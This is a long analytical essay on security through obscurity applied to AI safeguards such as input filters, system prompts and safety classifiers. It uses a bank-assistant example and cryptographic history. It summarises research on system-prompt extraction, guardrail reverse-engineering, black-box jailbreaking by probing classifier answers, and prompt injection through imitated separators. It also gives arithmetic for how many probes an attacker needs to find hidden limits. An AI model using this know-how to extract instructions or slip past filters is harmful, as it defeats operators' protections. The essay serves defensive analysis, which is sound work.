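Hiding whether the padding was valid was hard. Version 3.0 of SSL, a protocol for protecting web traffic, gave the same error for bad padding as for a message that failed its authenticity check. Vaudenay thought it debatable whether an attacker could still tell the two apart. IPsec, which protects internet traffic more generally, discarded the faulty message and only logged the error, but he thought an attacker could learn from the lack of a reply too. In February 2003 the *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, from the developers of a widely used encryption library, addressed attacks on SSL and its successor TLS that relied on timing.

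TLS 1.0 limited the damage in another way, by ending the session after a padding error. An attacker who guessed wrong had to start a new session, much as an attacker whose bank account is closed has to open a new one.

Vaudenay proposed changing the order of the checks, so that the receiver confirms the message is authentic before looking at the padding. An altered message fails the authenticity check, which the attacker can't pass without the key, so she never learns whether the padding is valid. A designer can sometimes protect a revealing check by putting one that attackers can't pass in front of it.

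### The same refusal from every layer

The usual remedy is to give the same refusal whichever check failed. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends one generic message for a failed login, whether the password is wrong, the account doesn't exist or the company has locked it. An attacker may still be able to tell whether a username exists by timing the reply, because a program that stops when it can't find the username replies faster than one that goes on to check the password. OWASP's example therefore does the same work whether or not the username exists.

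McKenzie and colleagues recommend much the same for AI systems. Refusals should look alike whether a classifier or the model itself produced them, and a request should go through every stage even if an early one has already flagged it, so that the response time doesn't identify the layer. This uses compute on requests that the system has already decided to refuse. They also recommend safeguard models that differ from any model an attacker could obtain and practise on.

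If it works, a uniform refusal raises the number of tries the attacker needs in the three-layer example from 150 back to 125,000. It doesn't help when the layers miss the same requests. Three layers with identical gaps let through one candidate in 50, so she needs 50 tries on average, whether or not she knows which layer blocked her failed attempts. A uniform refusal also doesn't stop her from imitating a trusted label.

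Secrecy also makes a system harder for honest users. OWASP acknowledges that generic messages may confuse people enough that they give up on the application, and suggests that companies decide whether to use them based on how critical the application is. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about an account she shares with her husband, and the filter blocks the question by mistake. If the assistant only replies "I can't help with that", she won't know whether to reword the question, log in again or phone the bank.

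Mistakes like this can become more common as layers pile up. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven-layer stack 100 harmless prompts, chosen as counterparts to the harmful ones. When tested separately, the layers refused a combined 60 of these prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. An engineer who investigated one of those 23 refusals by testing each layer separately would find nothing wrong, and the search is even harder if the system doesn't show where the refusal came from.

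For debugging, MITRE recommends keeping any necessary detail in logs, after considering what would happen if an attacker could read them, and never storing passwords there. The bank could show each customer a random reference number with the refusal and let support staff look up the cause. The number has to be random, because a code that always starts with the same digits when the filter blocks something would again reveal which layer refused the request. Staff also need to know what they may tell callers, or a thief could get the reason by phone.

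The bank can still tell a customer "This exceeds your daily limit of $2,000." She learns which check stopped her transfer, and also that her request got past the filter and the assistant. But both are supposed to pass ordinary transfer requests, and no rewording will get a larger one past the server. The bank can keep the uniform refusal for its filter, assistant and output classifier, where knowing which one stopped a request could help an attacker.

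## What attackers can learn by asking and testing

A uniform refusal hides which layer stopped a message, but the attacker still learns that it was stopped. With enough messages she may be able to work out the bank's rules for herself, and then it would hardly matter whether the bank had kept them secret. This is an objection to the argument that leaks make attacks easier, which assumed that she couldn't learn the rules as easily in some other way. OWASP partly accepts this objection, since it expects attackers to infer many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the system. *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting system prompts from commercial models, goes further and claims that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology".

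How well the objection holds depends on how the attacker gets her knowledge. In *extraction*, she gets the model to repeat the text of its instructions. In *inference*, she watches how the system treats many requests and reconstructs a rule that would explain it. In *boundary testing*, she learns which requests the system blocks without learning the rule, for example that one wording gets through the filter and another doesn't. Inference and boundary testing also work on layers of the system whose rules the model has never received.

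### Getting the model to repeat its instructions

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a November 2026 study, named Nevan, that tried to extract secrets from 363 models. These were the text models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a short system prompt containing a random string of 16 letters and digits, and was told never to reveal the string in any form or confirm guesses about it. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. An attack succeeded if the exact string appeared in a reply.

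The attacker got the string out of 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 couldn't be tested, for example because they produced only audio, and the other 50 answered without ever revealing the string. Most of the leaks took little effort. Techniques the researchers had prepared accounted for 234 of them, and the agent found another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. In most of the successful conversations, the attacker sent only one message. A company that builds on one of these models gains very little by keeping its prompt secret.

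The 50 models that did not reveal their secrets include many of the newest and most capable, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Near the end, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations, which yielded only one more secret. *Just Ask* made its claim in January 2026, before these three models came out, and the claim looks too strong for them, at least against this attacker. But Serpa and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't show that other attempts would fail. They also noticed that one of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaves in a way that might let an attacker recover the secret indirectly, somewhat like Vaudenay's padding oracle.

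A random string is convenient for researchers because a model can't produce it by luck. An attacker who extracts a real prompt gets plausible text and has to judge whether any of it is made up. But the string is meaningless, which limits what the study can show. The study didn't test whether a model would be less likely to reveal a customer's card number than 16 random characters, or more likely to reveal an ordinary instruction it hadn't been told to keep secret. It also counted only exact copies, so it missed cases where a model revealed the string in pieces or in code.

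The short prompt probably made extraction easier too. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an older extraction method on prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The method recovered less as prompts became longer and more elaborate, and even less when the system showed users only its final answer. The researchers' own method did better, but on GPT-4o it recovered only about 31% of a prompt's key terms, such as tool names and limits on behaviour. In a separate test, adding an instruction to ignore extraction requests cut their method's recovery from about 50% of the key terms to 15%.

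### Making the stolen text useless

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, accepted that attackers would get hold of system prompts and tried to make the stolen text worthless. Their method replaces the prompt with one that has the same effect on the model but doesn't reveal the original instructions. It starts with a random replacement, runs the model on sample requests with both the original and the replacement, and measures how much the answers differ. It then adjusts the replacement to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

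Pape and colleagues built two versions of the replacement prompt. One is still a string of tokens. The other is a series of numbers like those a model uses internally to represent words, but these numbers don't match any actual words, so the model has no text to recite. The second version's answers stayed close to the original prompt's on eight measures of similarity. They then attacked this version in three ways. The most successful attack required full access to the model and the obfuscated prompt, and even then it recovered single words but no meaningful text.

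The stronger version needs access to the layer of the model that turns words into numbers. A company running an open model has that access, but one that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually doesn't. Two years later, Li and colleagues still list obfuscation as a defence others have proposed, but they tested the plain instruction instead because it is easier to deploy.

Even better engineering can't make obfuscation hide how a model behaves, because the replacement prompt is also useless to the company unless it makes the model behave like the original. If the bank obfuscated its assistant's prompt, a customer who asked to send $2,500 would get the same refusal as before, and a thief could learn just as much from it. The technique can protect wording that a company regards as its property, which was the main aim of the 2024 paper, but it does much less to protect a rule that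 anyone can observe in action.

### Finding a hidden limit in 14 tries

Suppose the bank's limit applied to each transfer separately, and the bank kept it secret. An attacker knows only that it is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 10,000. She can send money from one of her own accounts to another and see whether the transfer goes through.

One yes-or-no answer has two possible outcomes, two answers have four possible combinations, and k answers have 2ᵏ. If two different limits gave her the same sequence of answers, she couldn't tell them apart, so she needs at least as many possible sequences as there are possible limits. To identify one of N possibilities, she therefore needs

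2ᵏ ≥ N, which is the same as k ≥ log₂ N.

Thirteen answers have 8,192 combinations, which is too few for 10,000 limits. Fourteen have 16,384, so she needs at least 14 probes.

She can reach that minimum by halving the range with each probe. She first tries to transfer $5,001. If the transfer goes through, the limit is between $5,001 and $10,000, and if it doesn't, the limit is between $1 and $5,000. Either way, 5,000 possibilities remain. The next probe leaves 2,500, and the fourteenth leaves one.

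Suppose each probe carries a 2% risk that the bank will notice and close her account. The chance that she completes all 14 is 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75, so the bank has about a 25% chance of catching her first. If she can open new accounts and carry on where she left off, she always finds the limit and loses an average of only 0.28 accounts. If she guesses that the bank chose a round number, such as a multiple of $500, there are only 20 possibilities up to $10,000, so five probes would be enough, with about a 10% chance of getting caught.

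Keeping the limit secret slows the attacker down and makes her probing visible, but it doesn't by itself stop her from finding the limit. If she sends one probe a day, she needs two weeks, and the bank's logs will show a series of odd amounts closing in on a single figure. The delay helps if the bank changes the limit or closes her account in the meantime, and the logs help if somebody reads them. If the bank does none of these things, secrecy has only forced her to make 14 transfers.

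The delay may also end for all attackers once one of them finds a rule and publishes it. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that contain the system prompts of more than 30 AI products.

### Answers that are wrong or missing

The 14 probes are enough only if every answer is correct. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a theoretical result that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier she could efficiently learn from examples, but that her success depends on how the defender randomises the answers.

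Suppose the bank's server gave the wrong answer one time in ten. The attacker could send each amount three times and take the majority answer. That would take 42 probes and raise her chance of getting caught to 57%, and about a third of the time she would still make a mistake somewhere in the search. But the bank would also refuse one in ten of its honest customers' transfers and let through some that it should have stopped. According to the survey, the defender's best policy is often not to randomise at all.

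A rule with no visible effect is much harder to infer. The bank's staff also review transfers above $1,500. If they do this days later and the customer notices nothing, a transfer of $1,499 looks the same to her as one of $1,501, and even 14,000 probes wouldn't reveal the threshold. She might learn something if the bank phoned her or closed her account, but she would have trouble telling which transfer had caused it. The bank therefore gains much more from keeping this threshold secret than from hiding its transfer limit.

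### Long lists and trained filters

A list of forbidden terms takes many more answers to infer than a single number does. If a filter might block any combination of 200 terms, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible lists. If every combination is equally likely, the attacker needs log₂(2²⁰⁰) = 200 yes-or-no answers, one for each term, in whatever order she asks. If each probe carries a 2% risk that the bank will close her account, she has less than a 2% chance of finishing.

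If most of the terms are harmless, she can use fewer messages by testing many terms in each. If the filter lets a message through, she has cleared every term in it. If it blocks the message, she has to find out which terms caused the block. Researchers who study censorship have the same problem with chat apps and search engines that block messages without giving a reason. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) presents a method that needed, on average, 10.3% as many test messages as the previous one.

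Patient researchers can recover many of the rules on a secret list this way. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) reports more than 60,000 different censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had plenty of time and little to fear from a blocked search. Such testing finds only rules about terms someone thinks to try, so the number still hidden is unknown.

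Many AI filters learn from examples, so they have no list to recover. An attacker can still collect a filter's decisions and train a copy on them. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trained a small open model to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and spent less than $85 on queries. They report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time.

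Yao and colleagues calculated that figure from a multiple-choice questionnaire about ethical values and never saw the real rules, so it doesn't show that anyone could buy a company's rules for a small sum. Two systems can agree about ethics in general while blocking different requests. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a separate moderation model gave ChatGPT's answers an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201. An attacker who practised on the copy would probably often expect ChatGPT to answer requests that it would refuse.

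Among other countermeasures, Yao and colleagues suggest changing a safeguard's rules over time, so that an attacker's copy goes out of date. The attacker would then be delayed again after each change.

### Getting through without learning the rule

An attacker who wants one harmful answer only needs a message that passes the filter and still asks for what she wants. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) analyses this problem for a family of fairly simple classifiers, in which either the allowed inputs or the blocked ones form a region with no dents or holes. The attacker can search for an allowed input close to the one she would like to send without reconstructing the classifier or mapping its whole boundary. The number of queries she needs is polynomial in the number of features. This means roughly that doubling the features multiplies the queries by a fixed factor,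 whereas exponential growth would square them.

Getting past a language filter can take far more than log₂ N probes. In the earlier example with three layers, one candidate message in 125,000 got through. Finding it in about 17 probes (log₂ 125,000) would require each probe to rule out half of the remaining candidates. But the attacker can only send the bank one message at a time, and a refusal rules out only that message and perhaps a few like it. A dollar limit is easy to find because a single refusal also rules out every larger amount.

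In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* showed that an attacker can defeat strong commercial classifiers using only their block-or-allow answers. The attack triggers so many flags that an ordinary user would probably lose their account, but the flags are useful only if the company looks at them together.

### The difference a leak makes

The objection is correct that attackers can often find the rules themselves, but doing so takes work and carries risk. The value of keeping a rule secret is the extra work and risk an attacker faces without it. The table shows how much of each is involved in finding several kinds of rule with yes-or-no probes, where each probe carries a 2% risk of closure. An attacker who has read the rule needs none of these probes.

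| What the attacker wants to know | Possibilities | Fewest probes | Chance of closure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that is a multiple of $500 | 20 | 5 | 10% |
| A limit that is a multiple of $100 | 100 | 7 | 13% |
| A limit in whole dollars | 10,000 | 14 | 25% |
| Which of 50 terms a filter blocks | 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 64% |
| Which of 200 terms a filter blocks | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 | 98% |

Attackers can discover a limit set at a round number so easily that the bank loses almost nothing by printing it in its terms and conditions. Keeping a long list secret can make it much harder to learn, provided that attackers can't easily replace their accounts and the bank notices probing.

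Measuring the gap on real systems is harder than calculating it. Li and colleagues tried to get a chatbot to print a specific harmless phrase against its instructions. They succeeded 13% of the time without its system prompt, and between 41% and 77% of the time when they included a version of the prompt that they had extracted. But they also worded the attack differently in the two cases, and much of the improvement probably came from the new wording. The success rate tripled to 41% even with an extraction method that had recovered less than 1% of the prompts' key terms.

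## Kerckhoffs's principle and the difference between a key and a rule

In the examples so far, an attacker needed between 5 and 200 probes to learn one of the bank's secrets. Cryptographers rely on secrets too, but theirs would take longer than the age of the universe to guess, and they assume that attackers know everything else about the system. Security engineers trace this approach to an article from 1883 and often apply it to secrets of every kind. The article and two later texts cited alongside it make narrower claims.

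### What the original texts claim

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, wrote *La cryptographie militaire* for a French military journal. The telegraph was changing how armies sent orders, and Guillot's *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* stresses the effect on military cipher services. The French army used a codebook, and with few exceptions only commanders-in-chief sent messages in cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that many officers could use for years.

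Kerckhoffs set six requirements for such a system. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, codebooks and machines secret, not the key. If many officers carried secret equipment, the army could lose the secret in any battle. The third requirement is that officers can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people often forget the part about changing the key. Kerckhoffs considered changing the key essential but warned against counting on it during a long campaign.

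Kerckhoffs thought many ingenious secret methods would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. But for the army, he went further than his second requirement. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, made the idea an assumption in his calculations in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). People usually shorten his version to "the enemy knows the system". Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the method and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key she chose. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and he expected enemies to find out any system eventually.

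Shannon also answered the objection that the assumption is unrealistic. If the enemy doesn't know which of several methods the sender used, the choice of method counts as part of the key. An army that hides which of eight ciphers it uses adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits (binary digits) to its key, and the enemy has to make up to eight times as many guesses. By this measure, keeping the design secret adds some security, but usually very little.

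Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of *open design*, a defence should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

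They come closest to asking for publication, since they write that the design should not be secret. But a company could get much of the benefit they describe by showing its design only to outside reviewers. None of the three texts requires designers to publish. Steve Bellovin, quoted on the reference page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads Kerckhoffs as saying neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the security tradition to AI and also find no duty to disclose every detail.

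### Why a cipher can survive an informed enemy

A *key* is a small, random, replaceable secret that carries the security of a whole system. Many modern ciphers use a key of 128 bits, which a computer picks as if it were tossing a coin 128 times. There are

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible keys, and an attacker who tries them one after another needs half that number of guesses on average. At a trillion guesses a second, this takes about 5.4 billion billion years. With a million such machines it still takes 5.4 trillion years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe. The calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the cipher, so publishing the cipher doesn't change the answer.

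A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a secret hard to guess. The bank's list of 200 terms had far more possible versions than a 128-bit key, but 200 probes recovered it because each answer settled one term. A wrong guess at a key rules out only that key, but if a faulty device revealed whether each bit was right, 128 tries would be enough to find it, as with the lock that clicked.

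The calculation also covers only guessing the key. It holds only if the cipher has no shortcut, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many experts have looked for shortcuts without finding a practical one. An attacker may also be able to decrypt messages without finding the key, as in Vaudenay's padding attack.

A thief who gets the key can read everything its owner sends until the owner replaces it. The owner can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, and it works as well as the old one. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

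Every user can have a different key, which limits what one theft exposes. If a computer draws the keys independently, a thief who steals a thousand of them learns nothing about the next. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes from the second and third requirements that any system should have as few secrets as possible and that they should be easy to replace.

### The bank's rules against the same tests

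The bank chose a $2,000 limit because that amount suits its customers, and it blocks questions about other people's accounts because the law and common sense require it. An attacker can follow the same reasoning to guess the rules. The earlier figure of 200 probes doesn't apply to real lists of rules, because it assumed that every possible list was equally likely. Nobody can calculate how many guesses she would need, because that depends on how well she understands banks.

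Replacing a leaked rule is hard because the new rule has to do the same job. If the filter's privacy rule leaks, the bank can't switch to a different view of privacy. It can reword the rule or close a gap, but most of what the attacker learned will remain true. Changing the limit from $2,000 to $1,300 would inconvenience honest customers, and an attacker could find the new limit with a few probes.

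The bank also applies the same rules to everyone, so one leak helps every attacker. An attacker who learns one rule can often infer others, for example when several layers copy the same policy.

A rule set therefore fails all four tests, but a rule, unlike a key, can still protect a system after attackers learn it. For example, a limit that the server enforces holds even when everyone knows it. Such a rule meets Kerckhoffs's second requirement without any secret of its own, although the server still needs passwords to identify whose money it is moving.

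### Passwords, ports and other hard cases

Many secrets have some properties of a key and lack others.

| Secret | Random | Cheap to replace | Differs between users | Independent of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Password | If a computer picks it | Yes | Usually | If the user doesn't reuse it |
| Non-standard port number | Sometimes | Fairly | No | Sometimes |
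| Random inspection schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden marker | Sometimes | Not in copies already sold | If the maker varies it | Until buyers compare copies |
| System prompt | No | Fairly | Rarely | No |
| Classifier weights | Only at the start of training | No | Rarely | No |

A password of ten random letters and digits has 62¹⁰ possible values, about as many as a 60-bit key. A customer who picks one of the million most common passwords has at most 20 bits, and if she uses it on several sites, a leak from one lets attackers into her accounts on the others.

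A computer uses port numbers, from 0 to 65,535, to direct incoming connections to the right program. Remote login usually uses port 22, and some administrators hide it by moving it to another port. The port number then acts as a key, but it is far too short. Even a random choice gives at most 16 bits, and a program that tries 1,000 ports a second gets through all of them in about a minute.

**Inspection schedule.** Suppose the bank's staff check one transfer in ten, which a computer picks at random. The bank can announce this policy because a thief who has read it still can't tell which transfers they will check. She has a 90% chance of getting away with any single transfer, but her chance of escaping every check over 20 transfers is only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. The schedule passes all four tests in the table. It protects well against repeated theft, provided that the thief has to stop once she is caught,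 but it does little against a single large theft.

A mapmaker may add a street that doesn't exist as a hidden marker, so that a rival who copies the map also copies the mistake. If every map has the same false street, one person who spots it can warn every copier. A different false street in each buyer's map also shows whose copy the rival used, but two buyers who compare their maps can find both streets. Shannon left this kind of concealment out of his theory.

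A random string in a system prompt resembles a key, but a key must also be stored somewhere safe. In Serpa and colleagues' study, the random strings still leaked from most models, though some newer ones resisted the attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures and extracted every secret in the prompt from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise a known string much more easily than a paraphrased rule, so this result is weak evidence about hiding the rest of a prompt.

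A classifier may have billions of weights, and its training usually starts from random numbers, so no attacker could guess them all. But she only needs a message that the classifier misjudges, and another classifier with similar training may misjudge the same one. Replacing the weights requires retraining, probably on much the same data, so many of the old errors may return.

### Whether an AI safeguard has a key

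Parts of the bank's stack have ordinary keys, such as the customer's password. It's less clear whether the filter and the trained refusals, which judge what a message means, have anything similar. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) argues that most defences of classifiers lack a secret key, without which the defender has no information advantage over the attacker.

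The argument that filters like the bank's have no key starts from what the attacker lacks. For a cipher, this is the key, and the designer can calculate how many guesses it would take to find it. Against the bank's filter, the attacker lacks a harmful message that the filter wrongly allows. Such messages almost certainly exist, but the bank doesn't know which ones they are, because it would fix any error it knew about. The filter's security therefore depends on attackers not finding these errors. The bank can't count them or replace them on a schedule, and it may not notice when somebody finds one. Details of the filter's rules, training data or scores can all help an attacker find them, whereas the design of a good cipher reveals nothing about the key.

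One reply is that the bank could build a key into the filter by making some decisions random, changing the filter every week, or giving each customer a different version. An attacker who knew the whole method would still lack the key.

A randomly chosen threshold may stop a thief no better than a fixed one if she knows the range. The bank's staff now review every transfer above $1,500. Suppose that instead a computer draws a new threshold each morning between $1,000 and $1,500. A thief who knows the range but not today's number sends $999 instead of the $1,499 she sent before. The bank has gained something, but a fixed threshold of $1,000 would have limited her just as much, although staff would have had more transfers to review. Against a thief this careful, the protection comes from the bottom of the range, which is a rule rather than a key.

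Random choices can't act as a key if some input gets through whatever the computer draws. The bank can see that every amount up to $1,000 always gets through. Nobody can list the messages that will always get through a randomised message filter, so researchers have to attack the filter to find out how much protection the randomness adds.

### How randomised image classifiers fared

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small for people to notice that the classifier misclassifies as a result. To make one, an attacker calculates which small change to the pixels would push the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer, makes that change, and repeats. Several groups of researchers tried to disrupt this calculation by randomly changing each image before the classifier processed it.

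In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences presented at a machine-learning conference, some of which used randomness. They assumed an attacker much like Shannon's, who knows the classifier, the defence and the probability of each random choice, but not which choice is made.

One defence enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a blank frame. There are 12,528 ways to do this, equivalent to a key of less than 14 bits. The designers' own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack that covered many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues adjusted each image until the classifier misread it on average over many random draws, so they didn't need to guess the combination. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted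 an attack as successful only if the classifier misread the image ten times out of ten.

A cipher would be worthless if a single key opened nearly every message. A longer key might not have helped here, because one altered image, like the $999 transfer, worked for nearly all the combinations.

Seven of the nine defences relied on making the attacker's calculation difficult. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partly. They couldn't show that the other two, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, were weaker than claimed. One of those two still classified 47% of altered images correctly without relying on secrecy. *Obfuscated Gradients* acknowledges that one of the broken defences, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know its exact process.

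Later designers tried more elaborate transformations, and one group claimed 24 times the accuracy achieved by training on adversarial examples. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) retested this kind of defence with stronger attacks. Earlier tests had been misleading because many of the transformations block the attacker's usual calculation.

Randomness can even weaken a defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who sends the same input repeatedly. If a random classifier catches the input with probability p on each try, it catches all N tries with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and 20 tries, that probability is about 36%. A classifier that isn't random gives the same answer every time, so repeating a failed attempt doesn't help the attacker.

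Penalties limit this attack but don't remove it. Suppose the bank's filter misses 5% of harmful messages and, as in the 20-route example, each failure has a 20% chance of closing the account. If the filter always gives the same answer, an attacker who picks one message blindly has a 5% chance of success. If it decides afresh each time and she keeps resending, her chance is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 21%.

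A message that gets past a fixed filter once will get past it every time, and the attacker can share it. Randomizing the filter makes a known bypass less reliable but gives an attacker who doesn't know the rules more chances to get through.

Lucas and colleagues also built versions of three random defences that always made the same choices. Two did about as well as the originals. The third, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it, classified 67% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the random original. Randomness seemed to help there, but alternating among only three noise patterns matched the original. Three patterns amount to a key of less than two bits, so the benefit can't have come from the key being hard to guess.

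### Giving the classifier a real key

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes an image classifier built around a key that the defender keeps secret. The defender divides each training image into small blocks, transforms every block according to the key, and trains the classifier on the results. New images go through the same transformation. The 16 pixels of a four-by-four block, for example, can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways.

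The designers tested attackers who assumed a key or averaged over 30 keys, and reported that the defence held. But success against the attacks its designers tried is much weaker evidence than a count of the guesses needed to find the key, since an attacker may not need the exact key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) also notes that the argument for such defences assumes the key stays secret. The key isn't easy to replace, because the defender has to train the classifier again.

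Different keys could limit what an attacker gains from one success. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred less well between classifiers with different keys, even when the classifiers had the same structure. A company could therefore give each user a version with a different key. The protection would depend on how many errors the versions share. In Yang's test of safeguards for AI agents, when one of two judges missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. If a bank's versions shared errors at that rate, an attack that got past one customer's version would get past another's about half the time.

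### Random separators for language models

Researchers have recently tried a similar idea against prompt injection. Developers often put separators around the user's message and tell the model to treat the text between them as data. An attacker who knows the separators can imitate them to make part of her message look like an instruction from the operator. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes that, for each request, the system randomly pick separators from a fixed set and one of several wordings of the system prompt.

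A fixed set of separators can leak, so *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) generates new ones for every request, using the time, a session number and a random value. These separators have all the properties of a key. They take under three millionths of a second to produce, and a leaked pair is useless for the next request.

The new version did better when its designers tried 16 attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. In one attack, the fixed separators leaked in 46.7% of attempts, and the new version eliminated this leak. Another attack, which disguised its wording and added urgency, succeeded 38% of the time instead of 88%.

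That 38% is far above what guessing could achieve. An attacker who can't imitate the separators can still write something persuasive between them, and the model may follow it even though the operator has told it not to.

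## The dispute over security through obscurity

Most of what a company keeps quiet about its safeguards is ordinary information about how the system works, rather than a key. The bank, for example, has to decide whether to hide its privacy rule, its list of blocked terms and its $1,500 review threshold. Security engineers have argued about such decisions for decades under the name *security through obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They disagree partly because people use the phrase for three different claims.

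### Three claims under one name

The boldest claim is that a system is safe as long as outsiders don't know how it works. Hardly anyone defends this in print, but some companies act as if they believe it. Hall and colleagues note that obscurity is still common in digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games.

A more modest claim is that secrecy helps alongside other defences. Miessler, in *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, argues that a defender shouldn't rely on obscurity but can use it as a layer, because a service that is harder to find takes more effort to attack. Even Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to work out what she is dealing with.

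Many security researchers go further and claim that secrecy does more harm than good. They say it keeps out people who would have found and reported flaws, and that losing their help outweighs any trouble secrecy causes attackers.

Secrecy can help on any given day and still do net harm over the years. People who say it helps are usually thinking of one finished system and one attacker, who either has or hasn't read the rules, while people who say it harms are comparing a system that outsiders have examined for years with one that they haven't. The bank's filter may be harder to attack today because its rules are secret, but also worse than if outsiders had read those rules two years ago.

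### The case against secrecy

In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (2002), Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush argued that obscurity does more harm than good. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote their main argument that hiding a flaw makes people less likely to repair it and more likely to exploit it. Users who hear about a flaw can protect themselves, but if experts keep it private, attackers may know about it long before most defenders do. Park and Park also cite Rebecca Mercuri and Peter Neumann's 2003 article *Security by Obscurity* among the works that treat the idea as a fallacy.

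Bruce Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, called public scrutiny the only reliable way to improve security. He also argued that secrecy leads to neglect. Before researchers routinely published bugs, he wrote, software companies denied that they existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers who knew no better bought the products. Park and Park cite recent research suggesting that this behaviour is still not uncommon.

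Secrets also get out. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagines Microsoft trying to tell only authorised technicians how to fix a flaw in Outlook, its email program. Thousands of people or more would need the information, and attackers would probably get it from one of them.

The Mifare Classic, a contactless card used for public transport and building passes, is a well-known failure of secrecy. Its maker, NXP, kept the card's cipher secret for more than a decade. In 2007 and 2008, one group of researchers reconstructed the cipher by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope, and another group worked it out from how cards and readers behaved. The cipher was weak because its keys had only 48 bits, so a machine making a trillion guesses a second could try them all in under five minutes, and flaws in the design meant attackers didn't need to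 try them all. In 2009, *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity*, by Nicolas Courtois, described ways of cloning the cards. Transport companies couldn't fix the cards they had already issued, because the cipher was built into the chip.

NXP's secrecy kept outside cryptographers from warning buyers before the buyers handed out the cards, though it didn't make the cipher weak. But the secrecy may also have given NXP's customers some years without attacks. If NXP had published the cipher at the start, the company might have replaced it with a better one, or thieves might have cloned cards sooner. Nobody can rerun the case to find out, and Park and Park give this as one reason they know of no rigorous data on the dispute.

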